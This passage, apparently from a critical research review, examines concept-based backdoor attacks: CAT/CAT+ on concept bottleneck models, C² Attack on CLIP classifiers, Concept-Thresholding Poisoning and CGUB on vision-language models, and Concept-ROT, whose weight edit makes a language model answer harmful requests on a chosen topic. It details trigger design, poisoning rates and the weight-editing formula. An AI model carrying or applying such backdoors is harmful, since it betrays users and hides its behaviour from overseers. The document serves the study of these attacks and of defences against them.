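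### Did the head learn from annotated or predicted concepts?

The published description does not make clear how the label head learned to recognise the trigger. Lai and colleagues say they trained their models jointly, with a concept weight λ of 0.5, which would mean that the head learned from the encoder's predictions. But their definition of the attack's goal uses f(c), the head applied to annotated concepts, and their training pseudocode mentions only the head.

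The attacker changes the concept annotations but leaves the photographs unaltered. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 photographs of crows without red wings, and the attacker marks 100 of them as having red wings, along with the other trigger concepts. These 100 photographs look no different from the other 900. Under the usual training penalties, an encoder that cannot memorise individual photographs does best by predicting about 0.1 for "red wing" on every crow, because it can learn how often the annotation occurs but not which photographs carry it.

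If the head learns from predicted concepts, it then receives much the same values for all 1,000 crows. Since 900 of them are labelled "crow" and only 100 have the target label, it still predicts "crow". It never receives a vector in which the trigger is fully present, so it has no examples linking the trigger to the target. If the head learns from annotated concepts, however, it can easily learn that link, because it receives 100 vectors that contain the whole trigger, all with the target label.

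Memorisation could reduce this difference, because a large image network can learn to recognise individual training photographs and could then predict the trigger for only the ones the attacker poisoned. The head would receive the trigger during joint training. Lai and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the training photographs and changed their colours, which makes memorisation harder but does not rule it out. Memorisation would help to plant the backdoor, but would not make the encoder predict the trigger for a new photograph.

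Neither explanation fits the results neatly. A success rate of 93.01% would be surprising if the head had never seen the trigger. If the head had learned from annotated concepts, its 512 hidden units should have been enough to learn easily that a fixed pattern of 20 values, present in a tenth of its training examples, always goes with the same label. This should be true of randomly chosen concepts and of nearly any target species, yet random concepts reached only 5.78% for class 0, and CAT+ reached 0.03% for class 176.

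The training code could settle this, but the project page of Lai and colleagues listed it as "coming soon" while the paper was under journal review.

Some of the measured success may also come from something other than a backdoor. CAT+ selects concept values associated with the target label, so writing 20 of them into the concept layer might cause even a clean head to predict the target. The many false labels could also make the head more likely to predict the target in general. This would help explain why some species are much easier targets than others and why random concepts work so badly. It cannot be the whole explanation, because CAT avoids concepts relevant to the target and still reached 90.61% for class 144.

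Writing the same trigger into an unpoisoned model and counting how many cases go to the target label would help to separate these effects, but Lai and colleagues do not report such a test. At their lowest injection rate on CUB, 1%, CAT+ already succeeded 57.70% of the time for class 0 with a trigger of 20 concepts. The success rate rose to 93.01% at an injection rate of 10%, which suggests that poisoning contributes substantially, but it is unknown how much of the 57.70% would remain without any poisoning.

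## Producing a concept trigger by changing the input

An attacker who can submit photographs but cannot reach the concept layer has to make the encoder produce the trigger. Lai and colleagues tested this by training a second neural network, Image2Trigger_c, to alter bird photographs. In April 2026 they reported that the altered photographs received the attacker's label 53.29% of the time, compared with 93.01% when they wrote the trigger directly into the concept layer. They conclude that CAT+ is a "tangible threat in practical scenarios". The experiment gives this conclusion some support, but it assumes an attacker who knows more than the one in their threat model, and it does not include an unpoisoned model for comparison.

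### How the image generator works

Image2Trigger_c is a U-Net, a type of network that takes an image and returns another of the same size. During training it receives a photograph x and returns an altered version x′ = x + δ, where δ is the change to each pixel. The victim's encoder then computes the concept values of x′, and the generator learns to reduce the penalty

L = L_concept + α · L_sim.

L_concept measures how far the encoder's values are from the trigger, and L_sim measures how far the altered photograph is from the original. The number α sets the balance between them. The larger α is, the less the generator can change the photograph to produce the trigger. Once trained, the generator alters any new photograph in a single pass.

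Lai and colleagues trained the generator on the CUB training photographs and tested it on the full CUB test set, using a CAT+ trigger of 20 concepts and an injection rate of 10%. If the full set includes photographs of the target species, correct answers on them would count as successes, but this could raise the success rate by only about half a percentage point.

Lai and colleagues report two measures of how much the photographs changed. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the average squared difference between pixels, was 32.4 dB. This corresponds to a typical change of about 6 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, was 0.92, where 1 means the images are identical. The researchers call the changes "largely imperceptible to humans" but report no test in which people looked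 at the altered photographs. Their caption to the example pictures mentions "current limitations in terms of image similarity".

The concepts a CBM displays can also reveal the attack. If the generator succeeds, a photograph of an ordinary crow appears with a list of attributes the crow plainly lacks. In the paper's human test, three computer vision experts looked at 60 concept lists, half of them containing a trigger, and tried to pick out the altered ones. They were right 51.7%, 48.3% and 48.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But their instructions were to avoid relying on the photographs or the labels. The test therefore shows that the trigger is hard to spot in a list of concepts, but it didn't measure whether a user would notice the trigger by comparing the list with the photograph.

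### Two accounts of the same number

Lai and colleagues also report the 53.29% figure in the August 2025 version of the paper, where they attribute it to CAT instead of CAT+ and call the experiment "merely an initial demo."

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | CAT | CAT+ |
| Success when written into the concept layer | 59.28% | 93.01% |
| Success through altered photographs | 53.29% | 53.29% |
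| Ratio of the two | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Photographs for which the encoder produced the trigger | 72.17% | Not reported |
| Image similarity | 0.0104, on an unspecified measure | SSIM 0.92, PSNR 32.4 dB |

Both versions use the same dataset, trigger size and injection rate. But CAT and CAT+ select their concepts differently, and two separate experiments are unlikely to agree to two decimal places. The later table may compare a result for CAT with the baseline for CAT+, or the earlier version may have named the wrong attack. The April 2026 paper does not explain the match.

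The two accounts lead to different conclusions about how much the encoder protects the model. Having to produce the trigger through a photograph lowered the attack's success rate by 6 percentage points in the earlier account, or a tenth of the successes, and by almost 40 points in the later one, or more than two fifths.

The 72.17% figure gives limited evidence about which attack Lai and colleagues used. If the label head responded to these photographs as often as it responded to a CAT trigger written in directly, the end-to-end success rate would be about 0.7217 × 59.28%, or 43%. The measured rate is 10 points higher, possibly because some photographs got the target label with an incomplete trigger, or because the generator also changed other concepts in a way that favoured the target species. With the CAT+ baseline, the same calculation gives 67%, which is 14 points above the measured rate.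 This could happen if the encoder's values were close enough to the trigger to be counted but not close enough to make the label head predict the target label. Lai and colleagues do not specify how close the values had to be, so the calculation cannot settle which attack they used.

In the later version, Lai and colleagues say the drop from 93.01% is due to the encoder's "lossiness". An encoder does discard most of the information in a photograph, but this alone should not hinder the attacker, because it lets many different photographs share the same concept values and so gives the attacker more to choose from. The limits of the generator are a more likely cause. It has to keep the picture similar to the original and makes its changes in one pass instead of refining them for each photograph. An attacker who accepted more visible changes, or used more computing time on each picture, could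 probably do better than 53.29% against the same encoder.

All these figures are for class 0, which is an unusually easy target for CAT+. Neither version reports an end-to-end result for any other species.

### Longer triggers are harder to produce

Writing 20 concept values into a vector is as easy as writing two, but making an encoder produce 20 particular values is harder than making it produce two. A simple model shows how quickly the difficulty can grow. Suppose the backdoor fires only if all k trigger concepts have the right value, and the generator gets each one right with probability r, independently of the others. The end-to-end success rate is then

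S(k) · rᵏ,

where S(k) is the success rate when the same trigger is written directly into the concept layer.

For the April 2026 figures, r²⁰ = 53.29/93.01 ≈ 0.57, so r is about 0.97. In this model, a generator that gets each concept right about 97% of the time still loses about 43% of the successes.

This number is only an illustration, because a change aimed at one concept often affects others too, and some photographs are probably harder to alter than others. With the same ratio of 0.57, the average reliability per concept could be as low as 57%, if the generator got all 20 concepts right on 57% of photographs and none right on the rest, or as high as about 98%, if every failed photograph lacked exactly one concept.

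The model is still useful for comparing trigger sizes. The table below applies it to the CAT+ results for class 0 at an injection rate of 10%. The first row shows the measured success rates with the trigger written in, and the other rows are calculated.

| Reliability per concept | 2 concepts | 8 concepts | 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 26.65% | 63.72% | 93.01% |
| 99% | 26% | 59% | 76% |
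| 97% | 25% | 50% | 51% |
| 95% | 24% | 42% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% | 27% | 11% |

The 20-concept trigger works best if the generator is very reliable. Below about 97% reliability, the 8-concept trigger works better, and below about 93%, even the 2-concept trigger works better than the 20-concept one. The best trigger size in the concept-space test may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who can change only the photograph. Lai and colleagues report an end-to-end result only for 20 concepts, so their data cannot show which size works best for such an attacker.

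The model assumes that the label head responds only when every trigger concept is present, which may underestimate long triggers. A head that has learned a pattern of 20 concepts may respond when only most of them are present. If 17 were enough, a generator that produces each concept 90% of the time would produce a sufficient pattern on 87% of photographs, but all 20 concepts on only 12%. A long trigger would then be more robust than a short one. An experimenter could easily measure this by writing partial triggers into the concept layer and counting how often the head still predicts the target.

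### Encoder knowledge instead of write access

In practice, training the generator requires the encoder's weights, and Lai and colleagues trained it against the victim model itself. The attacker in their experiment therefore needs knowledge of the encoder instead of write access to the running model. The attacker does all the preparation offline and then submits a photograph like any other user.

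This reduces what the attacker needs at test time, but it goes beyond the same paper's threat model, in which the attacker only reads and alters training data. Such an attacker may not have the trained encoder, because the victim trains it after the poisoning and may keep it private.

Such an attacker has the photographs and the annotations, so they could train a substitute encoder on the same poisoned data and train the generator against it. Whether the altered photographs would also work on the victim's encoder is unknown, because Lai and colleagues report no test of the generator on an encoder it was not trained against. They already had two suitable encoders, one based on a convolutional network and one on a vision transformer. They could have measured the success of an attacker who knows the data but not the model by training the generator against one encoder and testing its photographs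 on the other. A less demanding test would use two encoders of the same type that started from different random weights.

There is some reason to expect the attack to succeed less often on another encoder. At an SSIM of 0.92, the generator is unlikely to be visibly adding 20 new attributes to each bird. It probably finds small patterns of pixels that this encoder misclassifies as the attributes, and another encoder may not misclassify them. The size of any drop is hard to guess without running the experiment.

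The attacker must also get the altered pixels to the encoder intact. The victim's system first crops the centre of each photograph and resizes it, which could weaken the changes. Lai and colleagues do not specify whether they altered the photographs before or after this step. If they altered them afterwards, their test did not check whether the changes survive it.

### The missing comparison with a clean model

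Attackers can also change the concepts of a CBM that has no backdoor by using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026), a study of attacks on the concept layer, reports that small, targeted changes to the pixels can distort a CBM's concepts and cause serious misclassification.

Image2Trigger_c relies on the same weakness. It searches for small pixel changes that push the encoder towards chosen values, and it would work the same way on a clean encoder. Only the label head's response to those values depends on the poisoning. The 53.29% result therefore combines the ordinary fragility of image networks with the effect of the planted backdoor, without showing how much each contributes.

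To separate them, an experimenter would train a second CBM on the original annotations and labels and attack it with two new generators, both held to the same SSIM and PSNR:

- A generator that aims for the same 20 concept values. If its photographs often receive the target label, the trigger already contains ordinary evidence for the target species, as a CAT+ trigger may.
- A generator that aims directly for the target label and may use any concepts it likes. Its success rate is what an attacker with the model's weights could achieve without touching the training data.

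The second comparison matters more for judging the threat. If the clean model assigned the target label to 50% of the photographs, poisoning a tenth of the training data would have added about 3 percentage points to that share. If the clean model assigned it to 5%, the gain would be about 48 points. The published results don't rule out either case.

A defence test in the same paper provides indirect evidence. For each label, the backdoor detection method Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern of pixels that sends images to that label. A label with a backdoor usually stands out because an unusually small pattern is enough. Lai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a CBM that they had poisoned with CAT, with class 0 as the target. The pattern for class 0 had a size of about 25,233, measured as the sum of its absolute values. The sizes for the 14 other classes they list ranged from 24,596 to 25,490,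 and 11 were smaller than the one for class 0.

They rightly present this as a failure of the defence. But the same numbers suggest that the backdoor did not make it easier to move photographs into class 0 by changing their pixels, at least when every photograph gets the same pattern. Image2Trigger_c tailors its changes to each photograph and might find a shortcut that Neural Cleanse misses. The test also used CAT, whose backdoor for class 0 is weaker than that of CAT+. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the backdoor contributes little.

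A backdoor could still be useful even if the clean model were almost as easy to fool. An attacker with only the encoder would know which concept values to aim for without knowing how the label head weighs them. This advantage is limited because the concepts have public meanings. An attacker who wants the answer "albatross" could look up an albatross's attributes and train a generator to produce them. The backdoor would help if its trigger were easier to produce than those attributes, for example because it required fewer changes, but CAT and CAT+ do not select triggers for ease of production.

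### Feature-space and problem-space attacks

Malware detection researchers distinguish feature-space attacks, which change the values a classifier receives, from problem-space attacks, which change the real object from which the system computes those values. For a CBM, writing to the concept layer is a feature-space attack, and altering the photograph is a problem-space attack.

Changing an image is in some respects easier than changing a program, because any grid of pixel values is a valid image, while a careless change can stop a program from working. The attacker can also use the encoder's weights to work out which pixels to change. Pierazzi and colleagues had no such guidance when they attacked the Android malware detector, yet their attack took only minutes per app, so the difficulty of converting features into objects may not keep attackers out.

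Their attack also had an advantage over Image2Trigger_c. The code they transplanted from harmless apps contained the actual features that the detector used, so any detector that extracts the same features would find them. The altered bird photographs contain whatever pattern led one encoder to predict a red wing or a hooked beak, probably without showing either in a way that a person would recognise.

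An attacker could follow the malware example more closely by editing the picture itself so that the wings look red and the beak looks hooked. The changes would be visible, but they would not depend on one encoder's weights. This would only work if a picture could show all the trigger concepts together. When CAT sets all its trigger concepts to 1, its selection method does not rule out incompatible attributes, such as a short beak and a long one. An encoder predicts each concept separately, so pixel-level changes might still make it predict both, but no realistic picture of a bird could show both. A short trigger of compatible attributes would be much easier to depict, but on CUB, the two-concept CAT+ trigger was weak even when written directly into the concept layer.

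## Triggers that ordinary inputs already contain

An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs already contain. If the trigger is a racing stripe, a photograph of a car with one is enough to activate the backdoor, and nobody needs to alter the photograph or access the concept layer.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced backdoors triggered by features that ordinary inputs already contain, and called them semantic backdoors. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. One malicious participant made the shared model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Right after the attack, the model mislabeled these cars almost 100% of the time, but the effect faded as the other participants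 continued training.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. If the attacker used a backdoor with the advertisement itself as the trigger, they would not have to alter hundreds of billboards, as they would without one.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that semantic backdoors are still studied less than backdoors that use added patterns. Three recent attacks extend semantic backdoors by using the model's own representation of a concept to define the trigger.

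### C² Attack: changing only the labels

The CLIP model learns to match images with written descriptions, and its image encoder is a common starting point for classifiers. In *C² ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in such classifiers by changing only the labels of some training photographs. They assume the attacker fully controls the training data and process. The attacker does nothing to the model or its inputs after deployment.

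The attacker first picks a concept, such as "engine", and computes a score for how strongly the encoder's output for each training photograph points towards it. In the main experiments, the 1% of photographs with the highest scores received the target label. (An appendix gives the poisoning rate as 99%, presumably meaning the 99th percentile of the scores.) Hu and colleagues then trained the classifier, including the later layers of the encoder, on the relabelled data. They tested ten trigger concepts on each of three datasets:

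| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.1% | 96.4–97.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 85.7% | 83.6–85.1% | 93.5–96.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 76.6% | 73.7–76.2% | 90.0–93.6% |

On CIFAR-10, three concepts still reached 100% when the attacker relabelled only 0.1% of the training photographs, or 50 out of 50,000.

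These success rates are less informative than they look. In the CIFAR-10 tests for which Hu and colleagues name a target class, the target is "airplane", which is also one of the trigger concepts. The photographs that score highest on this concept are presumably almost all of airplanes, so relabelling them as airplanes changes little or nothing, and a clean model would also classify them that way. The comparison of four versions of the CLIP encoder uses only this pairing, so the 100% success rate on all four does not show that the attack works on each of them.

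"Engine" has a milder form of the same problem, because many photographs that score highly on it may show airplanes. Hu and colleagues do not report how many trigger photographs already belonged to the target class, or how many a clean model would have assigned to that class.

A rule that takes the top 1% of scores always selects 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, whether or not they show the concept. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, so 500 of them are unlikely to show an oven. The "oven" backdoor probably responds to some other feature that the encoder weakly associates with ovens. It may work reliably on similar CIFAR-10 photographs, but that doesn't show that a photograph of a real oven would trigger it.

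There is no separate figure for false activations, where the backdoor fires on a photograph below the threshold. Clean accuracy gives a rough limit. For "cushion", it was 96.4%, 1.7 percentage points lower than without the attack. The trigger occurs in only 1% of inputs, so even a small false activation rate matters. If the clean test set excluded the trigger photographs and false activations caused the whole drop, there would be about 170 false activations for every 100 photographs above the threshold. If the test set included the trigger photographs, intended activations could account for up to about one point of the drop.

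### Concept-Thresholding Poisoning: adding a phrase to captions

A vision-language model takes an image, often with a question, and writes text about it. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, which made such models add a fixed phrase to their captions when a chosen concept was strongly present in the image. A second attack in the paper, CGUB, alters concept values during training. As in C² Attack, the attacker controls the training data and the training process, but not the deployed model.

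A small auxiliary classifier gives every training image a score between 0 and 1 for the concept. The attacker sets a threshold that about 1% of the images exceed and adds the phrase to those images' captions. The attacker then trains only the adapter, which passes information from the image encoder to the language model. The classifier is not part of the deployed model.

The main tests used "dog" as the concept. The table gives results for two models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. CIDEr scores how closely a model's captions match captions written by people, and higher is better.

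| Model | Dataset | Success rate | CIDEr without the attack | CIDEr with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Flickr8k | 83.0% | 119.7 | 116.7 |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr30k | 100% | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| BLIP-2 | COCO | 96.2% | 144.5 | 139.9 |
| LLaVA | Flickr8k | 100% | 104.8 | 97.9 |
| LLaVA | Flickr30k | 95.8% | 92.9 | 83.8 |
| LLaVA | COCO | 100% | 137.8 | 118.0 |

Caption quality fell by only 3% to 4% for BLIP-2, but by as much as 14% for LLaVA on COCO. When the models answered questions about images instead of writing captions, the attack succeeded 82.4% of the time on BLIP-2 and 98.1% on LLaVA. The score for correct answers fell from 45.2 to 43.5 for BLIP-2 and from 57.3 to 53.4 for LLaVA.

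These results are easier to interpret than those of C² Attack because the added phrase, "bad model with backdoor injection", would practically never appear in a clean model's caption of a dog. Its presence is therefore good evidence that the backdoor was activated.

The success rates are imprecise because they count only test images above the threshold. Shen and colleagues give the example of 30 such images among the 1,000 in the Flickr8k test set. If the attack succeeded on 25 of those 30, the rate would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 93%. For BLIP-2, the team also kept the model version with the highest success rate on the validation data, a choice that favours the attack.

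The attack's success rate also varied by concept. For BLIP-2 on Flickr8k, it ranged from 70% for "grass" to 100% for several concepts, including "snow" and "water". Among more abstract concepts, it was 100% for "yellow" but only 35.7% for "curved".

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor works on photographs from a different dataset than the one used for training. For models trained on Flickr8k, the smallest dataset, the attack's success rate on COCO ranged from 45.2% for "man" to 100% for "skateboard" and "dirt". For models trained on COCO, the largest, it ranged from 83.6% to 100% on the two smaller datasets. These results matter for natural triggers because an attacker who waits for one to appear cannot choose which photographs other people submit.

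An experimenter could easily count false activations here by searching the captions of the other 970 images for the phrase. Shen and colleagues report only the quality of those captions, which would fall if either the phrase appeared in some of them or the model described images less well. They name "more precise control over backdoor activation" as a possible improvement for future work.

The threshold also makes the trigger a high score for "dog" rather than the mere presence of a dog. Most concepts in Flickr8k appear in 1% to 5% of the images, and dogs appear in more. With 1% poisoning, most dog photographs therefore keep their normal captions, and the model learns to add the phrase only when the dog is especially prominent or something else about the photograph gives it a high score. The published success rate doesn't show how the model would respond to an average photograph of a dog.

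### Concept-ROT: a topic as the trigger

The subject of a prompt can trigger a backdoor in a language model. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) plants such a backdoor by editing the model's weights directly. The attacker alters an openly available model and uploads it to a model-sharing site. A user who downloads it may then set off the backdoor with an ordinary question, without the attacker having access to the user's computer.

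Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in a language model's activations. Grimes and colleagues find the direction for a topic, such as computer science, by comparing the activations that different prompts produce. The dot product of this direction with a new prompt's activations gives a concept score, which measures how closely the prompt matches the topic. The researchers then edit one layer so that a high score leads to the output they want.

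The edit builds on an earlier method for changing single facts, such as making a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. If h is the input to the layer and W its original weights, an edit of this type changes the layer's output from Wh to

Wh + (a · h)d.

Here d is a fixed direction that pushes the model towards the new behaviour, and a · h determines how strongly. In the earlier method, a · h is large when the prompt mentions the Space Needle, while in Concept-ROT it is large when the prompt is about the chosen topic.

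Grimes and colleagues built a set of questions on eight topics, including chemistry, physics and ancient civilisations, and used 50 prompts on a topic to construct each backdoor. The edited model was supposed to answer any question on the topic with "No." and then stop. In a more harmful version, they made a model answer dangerous questions it would normally refuse, but only if the questions were about computer science. They report that most of the computer science prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, produced harmful answers.

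They argue that the edit preserves everything else the model has learned "by construction", whereas the fine-tuned backdoors they compared it with made the model worse at ordinary tasks. But under the formula, the layer's output stays exactly the same only when a · h is zero. A prompt on a neighbouring topic may have a moderately high score and receive part of the push, which could be enough to change the answer.

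The attacker can make the trigger more specific to reduce false activations, but the backdoor will then miss more of its intended inputs. Suppose computer science prompts score between 6 and 10, and physics prompts between 2 and 7. A backdoor that fires at scores of 6 or higher catches every computer science prompt and some physics prompts. Raising the threshold to just above 7 excludes the physics prompts but misses some computer science prompts. No threshold avoids both errors when the ranges overlap.

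### Why ordinary inputs can reach these triggers

In CAT, the attacker chooses a pattern of concept values and then has to find a photograph for which the encoder produces it. In C² Attack and Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, the attacker first scores real photographs, then uses whatever the highest-scoring ones have in common as the trigger. This meets the reachability condition, at least on the training photographs, and new photographs with similar scores are likely to meet it too. Concept-ROT also starts from real inputs, since it calculates the concept direction from the activations that prompts produce.

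This also makes the backdoor easier to learn. Unlike CAT's poisoned photographs, the ones relabelled in C² Attack share a feature the encoder can detect. The classifier can learn to connect this feature with the target label without anyone altering a concept annotation.

Concept-Thresholding Poisoning provides the clearest evidence that the image encoder's output already contains the information a backdoor needs to detect its trigger. Shen and colleagues never changed the encoder, and the backdoor still responded to dogs, snow and skateboards. The adapter only had to learn how to use that information.

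In Hu and colleagues' experiments with C² Attack, the attacker writes nothing into the running model. The photograph activates the concept, as it would in a clean model, and the trained classifier responds to it. If someone removed the relevant object from the photograph, the concept score would fall, and the backdoor should stop firing without any intervention inside the model. Hu and colleagues do call the trigger an "internal trigger" and write that the attack works by "directly activating or deactivating specific concepts in latent spaces", which, read literally, would mean that the attacker needs write access.

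The trigger is internal in the sense that the model represents it, but a backdoored model also represents a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign. When Hu and colleagues analyzed a backdoored CLIP classifier, they found that adding a small patch of black and white pixels to an image changed which concepts several parts of the encoder responded to most strongly.

They also compare C² Attack with a physical backdoor, which relies on a visible object. For seven concepts on CIFAR-10, the physical version succeeded 30.9% to 59.5% of the time, compared with 100% for C² Attack. They attribute the gap to the direct manipulation of internal representations, but they do not describe how they built the physical version. A simpler explanation is that photographs chosen by the encoder's own scores have similar representations in the encoder, which makes their link to the target label easier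 to learn. Photographs that only share a type of object may be much more varied.

The trigger can therefore fairly be called "internal" because the attacker defines it using a copy of the encoder, which they need before deployment. In Concept-ROT, the backdoor is also internal because the attacker plants it by editing the model's weights. Neither attack requires access to the deployed model's intermediate values.

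### Natural occurrence against control

An attacker who uses a common concept as the trigger can't stop other people from setting off the backdoor. If a service processes 100,000 photographs a day and 1% of them contain the trigger, the backdoor fires about 1,000 times a day, almost always on strangers' photographs. This suits an attacker who wants to reach many people, for example by adding an advertisement to captions. It is a problem for one who wants to affect a single photograph unnoticed, because any of the other activations could lead someone to investigate.

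Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose as the trigger either a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car's colour, or one that requires the attacker's involvement, such as a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns. The hat lets the attacker control when the backdoor fires, but the attacker has to make the training photographs and wear the hat in front of the camera.

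| Trigger | Who can set it off | Where the training examples come from |
|---|---|---|
| Common concept, such as a dog | Anyone, often by accident | Plenty of existing photographs |
| Rare natural feature, such as a striped wall behind a car | Anyone, but seldom by accident | A few existing photographs |
| Object that only the attacker owns | The attacker | The attacker has to make them |
| Several unrelated concepts together | Anyone able to stage or edit the scene | Possibly none exist |

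Rare features leave the attacker with few examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars in CIFAR-10, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 in front of striped walls. They held back three photographs of each type for testing, trained on the rest, and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three. The success rate of almost 100% is therefore based on only three original photographs per trigger.

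Rarer triggers had an advantage in their setting, though. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car backdoor despite having the fewest examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars resemble the other participants' photographs more closely, so further training is more likely to overwrite that backdoor. They also found that backdoors with common trigger sentences tended to disappear sooner in a model that predicts the next word a person will type.

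They did not measure false activations, which they call "not well-defined" for this type of backdoor because the model also correctly labels many real birds as birds. But the share of ordinary cars without the chosen feature that the model labels as birds is well-defined. Comparing that share with a clean model's would show how selective the backdoor is.

An attacker can regain some control by adding a natural-looking concept to the input. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people in photographs. The sunglasses match the shape and lighting of the face, so the result looks like an ordinary photograph. The attacker must control the input at test time, as with the stop-sign sticker, but still doesn't need access to the concept layer. If real sunglasses also trigger the backdoor, other people wearing them will set it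 off too.

Such triggers are easier to use in text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that rewrite a sentence to include a chosen concept, such as a waitress. When the trigger is a topic, as in Concept-ROT, the attacker can set off the backdoor by asking about that topic in any service that uses the edited model and accepts free text. Other users who ask about the topic can also set it off.

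Combining concepts is another way to reduce accidental activations. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* describes composite backdoors, which fire only when two specific objects appear together. If each object appears in 5% of photographs, independently of the other, both appear in 0.25%.

C² Attack's test with two concepts does not show whether such a trigger would work for CLIP, because it selected photographs in which at least one of the concepts exceeded the threshold. Accepting either concept makes the trigger more common, not rarer. Success rates were 93.2–96.7%, slightly below those for single concepts, while clean accuracy fell to 93.4–95.6%.

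The more concepts a trigger requires, the fewer ordinary photographs contain it. If each concept appears in a tenth of the 11,788 bird photographs in CUB, independently of the others, about 118 photographs contain a given pair, 12 contain a given set of three, and one contains a given set of four. In practice, features of the same species appear together far more often than this. But CAT does not select concepts for how often they occur together, so an attacker with a trigger of 20 concepts would probably have to produce a suitable photograph rather than wait for one.

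## What the attacker must control during training

CAT's trigger is hard to produce from a photograph because the attacker leaves the training photographs unchanged, so the encoder does not learn to associate anything in them with the trigger. An attacker with more control over training can create that association and then needs less access once the model is in use.

### Adding a visible cue

Suppose the attacker also pastes a small yellow square onto every photograph they poison. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 crows had false annotations, and the encoder did best by predicting about 0.1 for "red wing" on every crow. With squares on the 100 poisoned photographs, it does better by predicting 1 where it detects a square and 0 elsewhere. The label head then receives the full trigger with the target label, whether it learns from annotated or predicted concepts. At test time, the attacker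 adds a yellow square to any photograph, the encoder outputs the trigger, and the head predicts the target label.

An encoder would probably learn this link. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) observes that a backdoor works only if the poisoned inputs are hard to classify without the trigger. In a photograph of a crow without red wings, only the trigger would help the encoder predict "red wing". But Lai and colleagues did not test this version of the attack, and it fails if the victim uses a frozen encoder, which does not learn from the poisoned photographs.

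With the square, CAT becomes a conventional backdoor that passes through the concept layer. The attacker would not need an unusual pattern of concepts, because they could annotate the marked photographs with the ordinary attributes of an albatross, and a clean label head would then predict "albatross". The concept list would also look normal, because it would match the wrong label.

This makes the attack less stealthy, because anyone who looks through the training photographs may notice the squares. The victim can also process incoming images to remove such patterns. Shen and colleagues tested this kind of defence on vision-language models, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each image. Backdoors with image triggers largely stopped working, but Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, whose triggers are ordinary objects, remained effective.

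Someone who looks only at the photographs won't notice CAT, but someone who compares them with their labels can, because the poisoned crows are labeled "albatross". The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls attacks with false labels dirty-label and those with correct labels clean-label. CAT's main version is dirty-label with or without the square.

An attacker who can change only labels may still be able to plant a backdoor that is triggered through the input. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier attack on models that list everything in a picture. The attacker picks a combination, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and falsifies the labels of training images that contain all three. Ordinary street scenes can then trigger the backdoor, but the attacker cannot easily add the combination to a picture of their choice.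 The attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) avoids this difficulty by corrupting labels so that the model responds to a patch in the image. Both attacks use class labels, and it is an open question whether the second would work with concept annotations.

### Four kinds of power over training

The table lists four kinds of power, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power before deployment | Who might have it | Example | What sets off the backdoor |
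|---|---|---|---|
| Altering concept annotations and labels | A labelling contractor | CAT | A photograph that produces the trigger, or write access |
| Altering inputs and labels | A supplier of training data | The stop-sign sticker | The sticker in the photograph |
| Controlling the training procedure | An outside firm that trains the model | CGUB | A cat in the picture |
| Editing the finished weights | Anyone who redistributes the model | Concept-ROT | A question on the chosen topic |

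An attacker who controls training and one who can set the weights freely have similar power. The first determines the final weights, and the second could in principle install the result of any training run. The main difference is that an attacker who edits a public model does not need the victim's data or a contract to train a model for the victim.

Only the first row mentions write access. In the other three, the attacker has arranged for an ordinary input to have the desired effect.

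### CGUB: a concept layer that disappears before deployment

CGUB (CBL-Guided Unseen Backdoor), the second attack by Shen and colleagues, uses a concept layer only as a training tool. The attacker controls the training data and procedure of a vision-language model and wants it to stop recognising a chosen thing, such as a cat. The final layer of such a model normally turns internal values into a score for each possible next word. The attack has four steps:

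1. The attacker adds a second route from the internal values to the words. It passes through 100 concepts, such as "soft fur" and "pointed ears", and learns to agree with the normal route.
2. The attacker finds the 20 concepts that contribute most to the word "cat".
3. After removing all examples that mention cats, the attacker trains the model to keep those 20 concept values near zero on the remaining images.
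4. The attacker discards the concept route and delivers a model with its original architecture.

The training penalty in the third step has the form

L = L_zero + a · L_agree + b · L_caption.

L_zero is the average squared difference between the concept values and a copy in which the 20 chosen values are zero. The other 80 values are the same in both, so this term penalises only the chosen ones. L_agree penalises differences between the words that the two routes predict, so training makes the normal route adopt the change. L_caption keeps the captions sensible, and the numbers a and b set the balance between the terms.

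Shen and colleagues tested LLaVA models, trained on three datasets, on COCO images for which a clean model wrote "cat". They counted the attack as a success whenever the backdoored model's caption did not contain that word. That included captions that said "kitten" or omitted the animal, so they had another language model sort the successes by type. The substitution column below is calculated from those counts, which imply a test set of about 176 images.

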